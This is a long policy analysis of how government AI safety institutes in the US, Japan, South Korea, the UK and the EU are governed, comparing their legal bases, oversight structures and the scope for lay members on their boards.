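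The centre seems to have stopped publishing assessments. On 24 November the news item on its page was still its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. Earlier in the year the centre had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. Reports on Chinese models carry little political risk for an American government, and might even suit it. An unflattering report on a model from OpenAI or Google would be a harder test of the centre's freedom to publish.

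The White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Possible explanations include a lack of staff, the lack of a permanent director, or a decision to treat results as secret. In Britain, by contrast, the Prime Minister wanted the warning from the AI Security Institute's directors published.

### Reports of direction from the White House

Two news reports in autumn 2026, both based on anonymous sources, described White House officials taking a more direct part in running the centre.

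*The Information*, a technology news site, published the first on 12 October. According to CNA's summary, a White House official told the site that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre, which would have been around April, when Burns left and Fall arrived. The White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

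The second report came from the Associated Press on 8 November. Two former government officials said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

The two accounts are reasonably consistent and seem to come from different people, serving officials for one and former officials for the other, so something like this probably happened. But neither report describes a formal transfer, and *The Information* described a plan. The guidance of 16 October still calls the centre part of NIST. The Associated Press calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, which is misleading if readers take it to mean legal independence.

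The centre could report informally to the White House without any legal act. Kratsios or Cairncross can call its staff, and if Lutnick and Raman don't object, the staff will presumably do as they are asked. Agencies also routinely lend employees to the White House. Moving the centre there entirely would be harder, because Congress gives the centre's money to NIST and the White House can't simply take it.

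The Associated Press also reported an argument for the change, without naming anyone who makes it. Trump has mostly kept the government out of AI safety, and a centre closer to him might gain prominence and perhaps funding. The centre's budget of $10 million a year did not grow between autumn 2024 and autumn 2026, while the models became far more capable. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, although it is also one of the companies whose models the centre tests.

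British experience offers some support for this. The UK institute's chair at first reported directly to the Prime Minister, and the institute now has a much larger budget than the American centre. But Rishi Sunak and Andy Burnham both wanted a strong institute. Closeness to a leader helps when the leader likes the work, and Trump could have asked Congress for more money at any time without moving the centre.

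The critics who spoke to the Associated Press by name were worried about independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The timing doesn't show whether the White House had anything to do with the halt in publication. If the Commerce official was right about April, Kratsios and Cairncross were involved before the reports stopped, but the changes of director also came before then.

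One point in favour of the reported co-managers is that the Senate confirmed both, and congressional committees can expect them to testify. The president's personal staff are much harder to question. The Office of Science and Technology Policy also answers Freedom of Information Act requests, unlike the president's closest advisers.

Trump added another group above the centre on 4 October, when he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. They report to the president and his chief of staff. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department or NIST. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, according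 to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, though its work could be extended or passed to someone else.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told the Associated Press that these appointments frame AI safety as a matter of national security that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. This framing also matters for lay members, who can have useful opinions about privacy without a security clearance but would need one to read the papers for a secret meeting on bioweapons.

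### The rule on balanced committees

Outsiders who advise the US government usually do so under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It applies when an agency or the president sets up a group to give collective advice and the group includes people from outside the federal government. The group must have a written charter, announce its meetings, generally hold them in public and keep minutes.

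Under the Act, these committees only advise, and a federal official must make the decisions unless another law or the president specifically provides otherwise. NIST therefore couldn't turn an advisory committee into a governing board for the centre just by renaming it.

The Act also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. The reference to functions gives agencies a lot of room. If a committee's function is to advise on how to measure the reliability of a language model, an agency can argue that balance means a mixture of academic, corporate and government scientists. Federal guidance mentions the public at large among the perspectives an agency might need, but leaves the agency to decide whether it needs them.

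In 1989 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, considered almost this question. The campaign group Public Citizen sued because a committee on the microbiological safety of food had no consumer advocates, and lost. One judge thought the scientific members gave the committee enough balance for a technical job, another thought the balance requirement was too vague for courts to apply, and the third would have sided with Public Citizen. Food safety affects everyone, so the case for a consumer seat was at least as strong there as it would be on an AI committee.

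In 2020, however, a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing broke the rule because every member came from law enforcement. A committee on AI safety made up entirely of AI company executives could break it too. But the government could probably fix that by adding a civil rights lawyer or a critical academic, without appointing a lay member.

Congress can reserve seats for the public on advisory committees. The federal commission that advises on compensation for vaccine injuries must have three members from the general public, and at least two of them must be legal representatives of children whom a vaccine injured or killed. Most of the public seats therefore go to people with a direct interest in the subject. Separate regulations require a nonscientist on American research ethics boards, but they don't apply to advisory committees.

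### The bodies that already exist

Three existing bodies give outsiders some connection to the centre's work. None of them governs it.

| Body | Basis | Who chooses the members | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology | Act of Congress, 1988 | Director of NIST | Advises NIST on its policy, organisation, budget and programmes |
| National AI Advisory Committee | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Commerce Secretary | Advises the president and the office that coordinates federal AI research |
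| NIST's AI consortium | Research agreements | NIST, from organisations that apply | Does joint research and comments on drafts |

The visiting committee is the closest thing NIST has to a board. By law it has at least nine members, and a majority must come from US industry. Members must be "eminent" in fields such as business, research, engineering, labour, education or the environment, and they can't be federal employees. A well-known headteacher or union leader with no stake in AI might qualify, but only because of a distinguished career. The law doesn't reserve any seat for an ordinary member of the public.

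The committee also has a weakness as a check on the centre. The director of NIST, Raman, picks its members, and since July 2026 he has also been the centre's acting head, so he would be choosing the people who review his own work. He and Lutnick can't abolish the committee because it exists by statute, but the statute doesn't guarantee it much influence. It's unclear how active the committee was in 2026 or how much attention it gave to AI testing. The centre's page doesn't mention it or any other board or committee.

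The National AI Advisory Committee has a broader membership rule. The 2020 Act calls for people from universities, companies, federal laboratories and civil society, including civil rights and disability rights organisations. These are mostly stakeholder seats. Every member must also be qualified to advise on AI in areas such as research, ethics, standards or security, which would rule out many of the people a lay seat is meant for.

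This committee's first members took their seats in 2022 for three-year terms, so it needed new appointments or renewals by 2025, and it isn't clear whether Lutnick has made them. The committee still exists in law, because Congress exempted it from the rule that advisory committees expire after two years unless someone renews them. It also keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its legal name, since Trump's September order doesn't apply to statutes. But in the autumn of 2026, Trump asked a different group, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for a report on the risks of AI. Its members include David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar.

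The consortium is much larger and more active. NIST formed it around the original institute, and it opened in early 2024 with more than 200 organisations, including AI companies, universities and civil society groups. NIST asked applicants to describe the expertise, data or products they could contribute. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and widened its purpose to include promoting American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). By October it was called the NIST SI Consortium.

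It has limited influence. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST planned a group, Task Group 8, for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable AI agents. Members of the group commented on the October guidance before its release, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The companies that would follow the guidance therefore had a chance to shape it. This is sensible for voluntary technical advice, because the companies know what is practical. It would be a poor way to oversee the centre, and NIST doesn't claim to use it for that.

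A member of the public can't join the consortium as an individual. They could represent a consumer group, but then they would be a stakeholder. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance rule probably doesn't help either, because the Act generally doesn't cover research partnerships or meetings where participants offer their own views instead of agreeing on a joint recommendation.

The Super Intelligence Force has the broadest plans for involving ordinary people. Trump said it would coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as companies. But its members are all federal officials, so the people it consults have no seats on it. The Act doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, so the force has no duty to balance its membership or meet in public.

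NIST could still set up an advisory committee for the centre without waiting for Congress. The Commerce Department would have to decide that the committee served the public interest, consult the General Services Administration, which oversees federal committees, and file a charter. The charter could reserve two seats for people who have never worked for an AI developer and hold no shares in one. Those members could question the centre's staff in public and ask why it had stopped publishing its assessments. But Raman could ignore their advice, and a later Secretary could let the charter lapse.

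## Japan and South Korea: institutes hosted by an existing agency

Japan and South Korea each put their institute inside an existing public body that has its own legal personality. This places the institutes one step further from ministers than their British and American counterparts, but the institutes are not legal persons themselves. Neither has a governing board. The South Korean institute has had a basis in an Act since January 2026, so it is a good test of whether legislation leads to a board.

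### The agency that hosts Japan's institute

The Japanese government set up its institute in February 2024, about a month and a half after then Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the plan. It is hosted by the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which runs Japan's national exams for IT engineers and a computer-security centre. Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's first secretary general, said in *当日寄せられたご質問と回答* (2024), his answers to a seminar audience, that IPA was chosen partly because its security centre was already collecting information on AI. English slides from July 2026 call the host the "Innovation Platform Agency", but its Japanese name hasn't changed.

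IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a form Japan introduced in 2001 to move work out of ministries and into bodies with their own legal personality. IPA's staff aren't civil servants, and an AI company can sign a binding contract with IPA itself.

One Act sets the general rules for these agencies. The responsible minister appoints and can dismiss the president and auditors. The minister also sets goals for three to five years, after consulting a commission of outside experts. The president writes a plan to reach the goals. The minister must approve the plan and assesses the results every year. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency oversee IPA. IPA's current goal period began in April 2023, so ministers first set the goals for this period before the institute existed.

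The general rules don't provide for a board. The president runs the agency and appoints a few executive directors to help. The auditors come closest to providing independent supervision. They can demand reports from any staff member, and they must tell the minister about misconduct. But their job is to check that the agency obeys the law and manages its work and money properly, so they couldn't tell the president which AI models to test.

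Japan's parliament can add a board to an agency of this type, as it did for the Government Pension Investment Fund, which invests the reserves of the public pension system. Since 2017 a board of governors has made the fund's main decisions and overseen its president. Employers' organisations nominate one governor and trade unions nominate another. Both are stakeholder members, since employers and workers pay into the scheme. An AI testing team has no such contributors, so a drafter would find it harder to justify who gets a seat.

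### How the institute works inside IPA

Akiko Murakami, a former AI researcher at IBM Japan, has led Japan's institute since it opened. She also holds an executive post at the insurance group Sompo, where she became group chief data officer in 2025, according to AISI Japan's slides *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (1 July 2026). So an outsider already leads the institute, though she is an expert and not a layperson. Working for an insurer creates less of a conflict of interest than working for an AI developer would, but she would still need to recuse herself if the institute examined a system that Sompo uses or sells.

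The secretariat that works under her had about 20 full-time staff and 10 people who split their time with other jobs, Hiramoto told Mynavi News in February 2026 (*日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI*, 2026). They came from ministries, companies and research institutes. By July, Suguru Nishimura had taken over as secretary general, and Hiramoto was still a deputy director. The secretariat then had three groups, for strategy, evaluation research and security.

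Two committees link the institute to the rest of the government. The senior one is an inter-ministry council, which considers the government's policy on AI safety. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議 設置要綱* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2024) lists its 19 original members. Thirteen were senior officials from bodies such as the police, the defence ministry and the national security secretariat. The others were the heads of four research organisations, the president of IPA and Murakami. The founding plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (Cabinet Office, 2024), called for two or three meetings a year. The health, agriculture and transport ministries have since joined, bringing the number of participating ministries and agencies to twelve.

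The steering committee deals with the institute's own work. Its rules, set out in AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), call for it to meet about once a month to discuss important matters, and for a smaller group of officials and institute staff to meet about once a week. In March 2025 the committee had 25 members besides its chair. Twenty were officials, mostly heads of sections in their ministries, four came from the research organisations, and one was the institute's secretary general.

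The steering committee is better understood as a way for ministries to coordinate with the institute and with each other than as a board. Murakami, whom a board would oversee, chairs it herself. Neither the committee's rules nor the council's mention votes or provide a power to appoint or remove her, approve a budget or overrule her.

Murakami's accountability is also split. IPA's president is legally responsible for the institute's staff and money, while the council, which Japan's Cabinet Office runs, sets its policy. Murakami and the president are both members of the council. If the president thought a project was a waste of IPA's money but the Cabinet Office wanted it, the committee rules wouldn't settle the dispute. They only require the secretariat to ask the Cabinet Office for help when something needs coordination with ministries.

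In its annual report, AISI Japan contrasts Britain, where one ministry makes both policy and technical decisions, with Japan, where many ministries cooperate. It argues that being part of a government agency lets it promote safety policy directly. With twelve ministries involved, a guide on medical AI can reach health ministry officials early. The drawback is that all twelve have an interest in the institute, but none is clearly responsible for checking it.

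People from industry take part below the steering committee, in a working group on AI safety evaluation that the committee set up. The group has subgroups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checks that a product meets a standard). Its participants come mainly from the private sector, and ministries attend as observers, according to AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), the English version of the July slides. The participants collect examples of how businesses use AI and turn them into guides and reports.

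The Japanese slides also show a box for unnamed advisers that is missing from the English version. Such advisers could be outsiders, but the only link the chart shows for them is an arrow marked "advice".

### Plans to enlarge the institute

Japanese politicians have paid much more attention to the institute's size than to who oversees it. On 19 December 2025 a committee of the Liberal Democratic Party, which leads Japan's government, published *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), a set of urgent proposals. The committee wanted the institute to grow from 30 people to 60, with the British institute as the benchmark, and to become a body that the world's AI developers commission to test models before release. It also asked every ministry to lend staff and called for salaries above civil-service levels.

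Two of the proposals would change the institute's governance. The party wanted Japan's Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of the institute's work, with regular grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI. That would clear up some of the confusion between the office that sets policy and the ministries that oversee the host. The proposals didn't mention a board or any seat for the public. The July 2026 slides still name only METI and the Digital Agency as IPA's supervisors, but a note on the Japanese version dates that chart to April 2025, so the slides can't show whether the change has happened.

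On 14 July 2026 the Cabinet approved a revised AI Basic Plan, months after adopting the original. The revised plan calls for a substantial expansion of the institute's capabilities, with help from foreign governments and AI developers, according to The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. The main reason was the growing ability of AI models to carry out cyber attacks. A draft had put the institute in charge of evaluating these abilities and seeking access to the newest models, Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* reported. This would be a considerable change for a team that had mostly written guides and built free testing tools. The government could order it without changing the institute's structure, because that structure rests on committee rules and IPA's existing powers.

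### Japan's AI Promotion Act

The AI Promotion Act, in full force since 1 September 2025, doesn't mention the institute. Its four chapters, as set out in Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), cover general principles, basic measures, the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of the whole Cabinet and is headed by the Prime Minister. The headquarters can ask public bodies, including incorporated administrative agencies such as IPA, for documents and explanations. Article 8 asks ordinary people to take an interest in AI and to cooperate with the government's measures.

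The Act gives the state few powers over companies. Under Article 16 the government gathers information on AI, analyses cases where improper use has violated people's rights, and offers guidance and advice. Article 7 asks businesses to cooperate. Neither article carries a penalty (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026), so an AI developer can refuse to let the Japanese institute test a model, as it can in Britain.

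This may change. In October 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office convened a working group to review the law, and at its second meeting, on 11 November, officials presented an outline of new rules. Companies whose AI exceeds some level of capability would have to guard against specified risks and report to the government. The government could recommend action, and then issue orders with penalties for disobedience. Officials hadn't yet decided what that level would be or how to enforce the rules against foreign companies.

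The role of the institute was on that meeting's agenda, under the same heading as the government's powers. If companies had to send their safety reports to the institute, or if its test results could lead to an order, it would be much closer to a regulator than it is now. Hiramoto had described the institute in the 2024 lecture *AI 規制について* as a body that gives regulators technical advice. New duties wouldn't necessarily change how it is governed. In 2016 parliament let the government's cybersecurity headquarters delegate some of its monitoring of public bodies to IPA, and IPA did the work under its president, as before.

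The working group has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. On 11 November it heard from six companies, including NTT, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It makes sense to question the firms that would have to follow the rules, but nobody on the group represents consumers or workers. A lay seat at the institute will therefore probably come up only if one of the lawyers or professors raises it.

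### South Korea's institute and its host

South Korea's science ministry looked at the British, American and Japanese institutes before designing its own. In October 2024 it decided to create the institute within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, south of Seoul, and signed an agreement with 24 companies, universities and research bodies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Like the members of the American centre's consortium, these partners work with the institute but don't govern it.

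ETRI is a government-funded research institute with its own legal personality. The Act that covers such institutes has them share a single board at the National Research Council of Science and Technology, which oversees more than 20 institutes in fields from railways to traditional Korean medicine. Senior officials and outside members sit on this board, which chooses ETRI's president.

South Korea's AI testers are ultimately under a governing board that includes outsiders, but the board is far removed from their work. ETRI has thousands of projects besides the institute, and the council oversees other bodies as well as ETRI. A board member who wanted to know why the testers had skipped a particular model would have to go through ETRI's president and then the institute's director. The institute's own chart, Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization*, shows a director, a support section and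 three working sections (policy and international work, safety evaluation, and research), but no board or advisory committee.

### What the AI Basic Act says

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the Act came into force on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the institute among the organisations that the Act would put on a legal basis.

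Under Article 12, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. The institute's tasks are to define and analyse those risks, to study safety policy, evaluation methods, technology and standards, and to cooperate with other countries. It also helps with the safety duties that Article 32 puts on developers of powerful systems. The government may pay its costs. A presidential decree, which the Cabinet can adopt without a vote in the Assembly, sets the remaining details.

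Article 12 doesn't make the institute a legal person, say how the minister should choose its director or mention a board. The minister "may" operate the institute but doesn't have to, so the Act doesn't guarantee that the institute will exist. The Act also doesn't specify a host. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the minister's options for the new bodies as establishing, designating or operating them, so the minister can give the job to an existing organisation. The draft decree of November 2025 covered the institute's designation and operation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*.

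The Assembly did write governance rules for another body in the same Act, the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Articles 7 to 10 deal with the council, including its functions, its expert committees and the recusal of members who have a conflict of interest, according to the official English list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026). South Korea's President chairs the council, and most members must come from the private sector, as the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim explains. The lawmakers wanted industry to help lead AI policy, so they reserved places for it. They could have similarly required the safety institute to have a board with a few lay members, but they didn't.

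The council also gained some authority when the Act took effect. According to ZDNet Korea's *국가AI전략위, 조직 개편 '임박'…"분과 신설·10명 증원* (2026), it can now demand corrections from government bodies, and its vice-chair, Im Mun-yeong, said it would have real decision-making power, whereas before it was advisory.

Other articles related to the institute's field give it no powers. The minister is responsible for investigations under Article 40 and fines under Article 43. Article 22-2, added by an amendment of January 2026, uses the term "AI research institutes" for research bodies in general and does not extend Article 12.

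*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticised Article 12 for giving the institute too little to do. It recommended that the Assembly authorise tests of AI systems already in use, especially in high-impact sectors, and that the institute publish the results. This would probably do more for the public than a lay seat on the institute as it stands, because people could read the results. But the proposal would not change who oversees the testers.

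### Where a lay member could sit

In both countries somebody could appoint a layperson to a group connected with the institute. The amount they could decide varies a lot.

| Place | Who could appoint a lay member | What that person could decide |
|---|---|---|
| IPA's auditors (Japan) | The minister | Whether to report misconduct or bad management |
| Inter-ministry council (Japan) | The council, which can add members | Nothing alone, but could comment on government policy |
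| Steering committee (Japan) | The institute, since the rules allow extra members | Nothing alone, but could comment on the institute's plans |
| Working group (Japan) | The institute | Some of the wording of a guide |
| Research council's board (South Korea) | The government | Who runs ETRI, by vote |
| Presidential Council (South Korea) | The President | National AI policy, by vote |

Japan's steering committee would be the easiest for a lay member to join. If it added a school librarian, for example, she would hear about the institute's plans every month, which almost no member of the public can do now. She could ask why a guide to testing chatbots had so little on children, and one of the twenty officials there might take the question back to the education ministry. But if Murakami disagreed, she could do nothing more, and the committee could remove her by rewriting its own rules.

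She might have more influence in a working group. The healthcare subgroup writes guidance for a field where patients notice problems that manufacturers miss, such as a diagnosis tool that nobody can question. A patient on that subgroup could get a paragraph changed. The group's stated aim includes users' understanding of risk, though its members are companies, officials and experts. If the institute chose her because she was a patient, she would be a stakeholder member, but a healthcare group probably needs one.

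An auditor at IPA has the strongest legal position that a lay person could plausibly hold. An accountant who had never worked in AI could hold the post, demand the institute's records and report to the minister if she found, for example, that staff had hidden a test result to protect a company. Her duty would cover the whole agency, including its IT exams, and she would have to stay out of decisions about what the institute tests.

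South Korea has gone further than Japan in giving ordinary people a legal claim to take part, but only outside the institute. Article 3(5) of the AI Basic Act guarantees that people who have difficulty using AI products can participate when the government makes AI policy. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a draft decree due to take effect on 21 July 2026 extended this group to job seekers, farmers, fishers, women returning from career breaks and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. A farmer with no stake in the AI industry could meet most definitions of a lay member, although the law includes her because AI may leave her behind. She could use Article 3(5) to ask for a say in a national AI plan, but it would be much harder to use it to question the institute's choice of tests, because the ministry could describe that choice as research and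 not policy.

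## When putting a body in law gives it a board

South Korea's law gave its AI safety institute a list of tasks but no board, and a British Act could easily do the same. The UK Parliament can give a new job to a minister, whose civil servants then carry it out, or to an executive agency. It can also create an office held by one person, or a corporation. Of these, only a corporation normally has a governing board in law, and that board has lay seats only if Parliament reserves them.

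### Units and agencies inside a department

The Investment Security Unit, a team of civil servants, checks company takeovers that might threaten national security. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the government can block or unwind a deal and fine companies that fail to report one. The Act gives those powers to the Secretary of State and doesn't mention the unit. It doesn't need to, because under the Carltona principle, from a 1943 court case, a civil servant's decision counts in law as the minister's own.

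The unit therefore has strong powers behind it but no legal personality, board or lay members. Burnham moved it out of the Cabinet Office in July 2026, according to the UK government fact sheet that also covers the AI Security Institute's move into that department. The 2021 Act guarantees some openness by requiring the minister to report to Parliament every year on how the government has used the powers.

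Parliament could follow this pattern for AI. An Act could require a minister to test advanced models, give the minister a right to demand access to them, and require a yearly report on the results. This would be a big improvement on the voluntary agreements the institute depends on. But a minister could still give the work to a different team without going back to Parliament.

An executive agency is a little further from the minister. The Cabinet Office's 2018 guidance, *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*, describes agencies as business units that carry out a department's functions rather than give policy advice. An agency has its own chief executive and publishes its own accounts, but its staff are civil servants and it is legally part of its department.

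The minister appoints the agency's non-executive chair, if it has one. A framework document normally sets out the board's role, and the department can rewrite it with the Treasury's agreement. So a minister could turn the AI Security Institute into an agency and put two lay members on its board without an Act, and a later minister could remove them without one. Ministers absorbed the UK Space Agency into DSIT even though it had its own board. Civil Service World's *Lost in the frenzy to slash costs* lists this merger among several recent ones of the same kind.

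Testing would suit an agency fairly well, because it is a technical service with a clear product. The institute also warns the Prime Minister about where AI is heading, which is closer to policy advice and might have to stay in the department.

The government is still setting up arm's-length bodies, though the institute stayed an ordinary unit. The July fact sheet also announced a OneGov Delivery Agency within the "Cabinet Office Family" to run recruitment, pensions, security vetting and the government's cars.

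### From one commissioner to a commission

For decades, one person regulated data protection in the UK. Parliament created a registrar for the job in 1984, and the post later became the Information Commissioner, who could fine companies millions of pounds. The Commissioner was a "corporation sole", meaning the office itself was a legal person, so its contracts and court cases passed automatically from one holder to the next.

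The Commissioner had a large staff and a management board with non-executive members, but the decisions were legally the Commissioner's alone. So although the office had about as firm a basis in statute as a public body can have, with its own powers and a good deal of independence from ministers, it had no governing board.

An institution that consists of one person has no board on which to reserve a lay seat, so Parliament can only require that person to be lay. Until 2010, for example, the Legal Services Ombudsman, who reviewed the handling of complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, could not be a lawyer. This worked for complaints, but a lay head of an AI testing body would probably have to rely on staff for every technical judgement, with no colleagues of equal rank to help challenge those judgements.

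The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 abolishes the Commissioner's office and sets up the Information Commission, a "body corporate", which is a legal person made up of several members. Lord Leong, a government whip, told peers in March 2026 that a chair, a chief executive and other executive and non-executive members would make decisions collectively (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations*, 2026). Transferring power to a group took an Act because an earlier Act had given that power to one person.

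The change has also been slow. The schedule that sets out the Commission's membership came into force in August 2025, but the government didn't announce its seven non-executives until 15 July 2026. ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026) reported that DSIT was still looking for a chair, with applications due by 19 August, and that Paul Arnold would join the board as interim chief executive. The Commission wasn't due to take over the Commissioner's work until later in 2026, so a single commissioner was still in charge about a year after the schedule came into force.

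The Act divides the Commission's members into executives and non-executives, with no separate category for lay members. *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (Markson, 2026) reports that one of the seven non-executives is Scott McPherson, a former director general in four government departments. He may well have less at stake in data protection than a technology lawyer would, but he is also a Whitehall insider, and the Commission regulates Whitehall. A rule about lay membership would have made ministers consider whether his smaller stake mattered more than his Whitehall background.

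### A board without lay seats

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, was a corporation with a board from the start. Under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, the board's executive members are the chief executive, the chief finance officer and between two and five others. The non-executives are a chair, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and anyone else the Secretary of State appoints. The Secretary of State must appoint enough non-executives to form a majority.

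The executive team has at least four members, so the board must have at least five non-executives. The chair and the scientific adviser take two of those places, which leaves three. *Non-Executive Directors* (2022), from the recruitment firm Saxton Bampfylde, advertised three. With the maximum of seven executives, the board would need at least eight non-executives.

None of these places is reserved for a lay member. The Act controls the number of outsiders but puts few limits on who they can be. The scientific adviser counts as an outsider, despite being an expert, because he or she isn't on ARIA's staff. The advert asked for experienced people "who operate at senior levels" in a range of professions. Ministers could have chosen a hospital manager or a senior judge with no interest in science funding, but they had no duty to.

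A House of Lords amendment from Baroness Noakes, printed in UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*, would have disqualified people from being non-executives if they had been a minister or worked in a government department in the previous five years. The membership rules that Parliament passed don't include this restriction, and it wouldn't have limited the number of scientists and investors on the board.

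ARIA's non-executives are also fairly easy to remove. Under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, the Secretary of State can dismiss any of them except the Chief Scientific Adviser, either for being unfit or on any other grounds he or she "considers appropriate". Ministers can also direct ARIA in the interests of national security. An AI testing corporation would almost certainly have a similar clause, since much of its work concerns weapons and cyber attacks. A minister could then lawfully forbid it to study a dangerous capability, or to publish the results, even if its board had decided to do so.

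### The embryology authority's lay majority

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 it is a body corporate, with a chair, a deputy chair and as many other members as the Secretary of State appoints. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock had recommended a licensing authority with substantial lay representation and a lay chair, and Parliament put the idea into law as numerical rules on membership.

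Schedule 1 to the Act bars anyone who is or has ever been a registered doctor from being chair or deputy chair of the Authority. It also bars anyone who has been involved in keeping or using human eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and anyone who has commissioned or funded research of that kind or actively taken part in a decision to do so. "Practitioners" here means all of these people, including the funders.

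Practitioners must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the remaining members. At least one member must be a current or former doctor, and at least one must have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos. These rules have remained law unchanged since 1990, though Parliament has amended other parts of the schedule, for instance to disqualify bankrupts and people with recent prison sentences.

Suppose the Secretary of State appoints twelve members. The chair and deputy can't be practitioners. At least a third but fewer than half of the other ten must be practitioners, which means exactly four. The remaining six are lay, so with the chair and deputy, the authority has eight lay members out of twelve.

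A board of fourteen has slightly more room. Four or five of the twelve members other than the chair and deputy can be practitioners, which leaves nine or ten lay members, counting the chair and deputy. A board of six can't comply. At least two of its four ordinary members would have to be practitioners to reach a third, but two is half, and the formula requires less than half. Anyone who copies the formula should check that it works for their size of board.

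The lower limit ensures that the board has people who understand the work, and the upper limit stops them from outvoting everyone else. Because the chair and deputy are also lay, lay members outnumber practitioners by at least three at every size the formula allows. Practitioners will presumably have a lot of influence on technical questions, but they need to convince some lay members to win a vote.

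The definition has gaps. A nurse who has never worked in fertility counts as lay, since only doctors are excluded by profession. An investor in a company that makes equipment for clinics probably counts as lay too. A separate rule covers some of these cases by requiring a member with a direct or indirect interest in a licence to declare it and normally take no part in the decision. If the member takes part anyway, the decision has no effect. A similar rule would be valuable on an AI board, where a member might own shares in a company whose model was about to be tested.

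An AI institute that copied the HFEA's rule would need equivalents for its categories. People who have trained advanced models are the obvious match for people who have handled embryos. The funders' category would become a ban on anyone who has paid for AI research, which might have prevented Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, from chairing the AI Security Institute. The bar on registered doctors has no equivalent, because AI has no professional register.

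The HFEA's lay members have more security than ARIA's non-executives. The Secretary of State can remove a lay member only for long absence, for being unable or unfit to do the job, or for becoming disqualified. But each appointment can last at most three years, so a minister who disliked a lay member's votes could wait and appoint someone else.

The law also doesn't guarantee that lay members will take part in every decision. If several lay seats fell vacant at once, the authority's decisions would still be valid, because Schedule 1 protects them from challenge over vacancies. The required balance applies to the authority as a whole, not to its committees. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) provide for a Licence Committee, an Executive Licensing Panel and a document that delegates the authority's licensing functions. A board can therefore have a lay majority while much of the everyday work happens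 elsewhere.

A testing institute grants no licences, so lay members who held their seats under the same formula might have less important votes to cast.

### The EU's AI Office and its committees

The European Union took a different approach in its 2024 AI Act. The Act involves outsiders through three groups, none of which governs the AI Office.

Article 64 of the Act requires the European Commission to build up the EU's expertise in AI through the Office. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Office has no legal personality, so a company contesting a fine would have to take the Commission to court. The Office's staff work in one of the Commission's directorates and answer to its senior officials.

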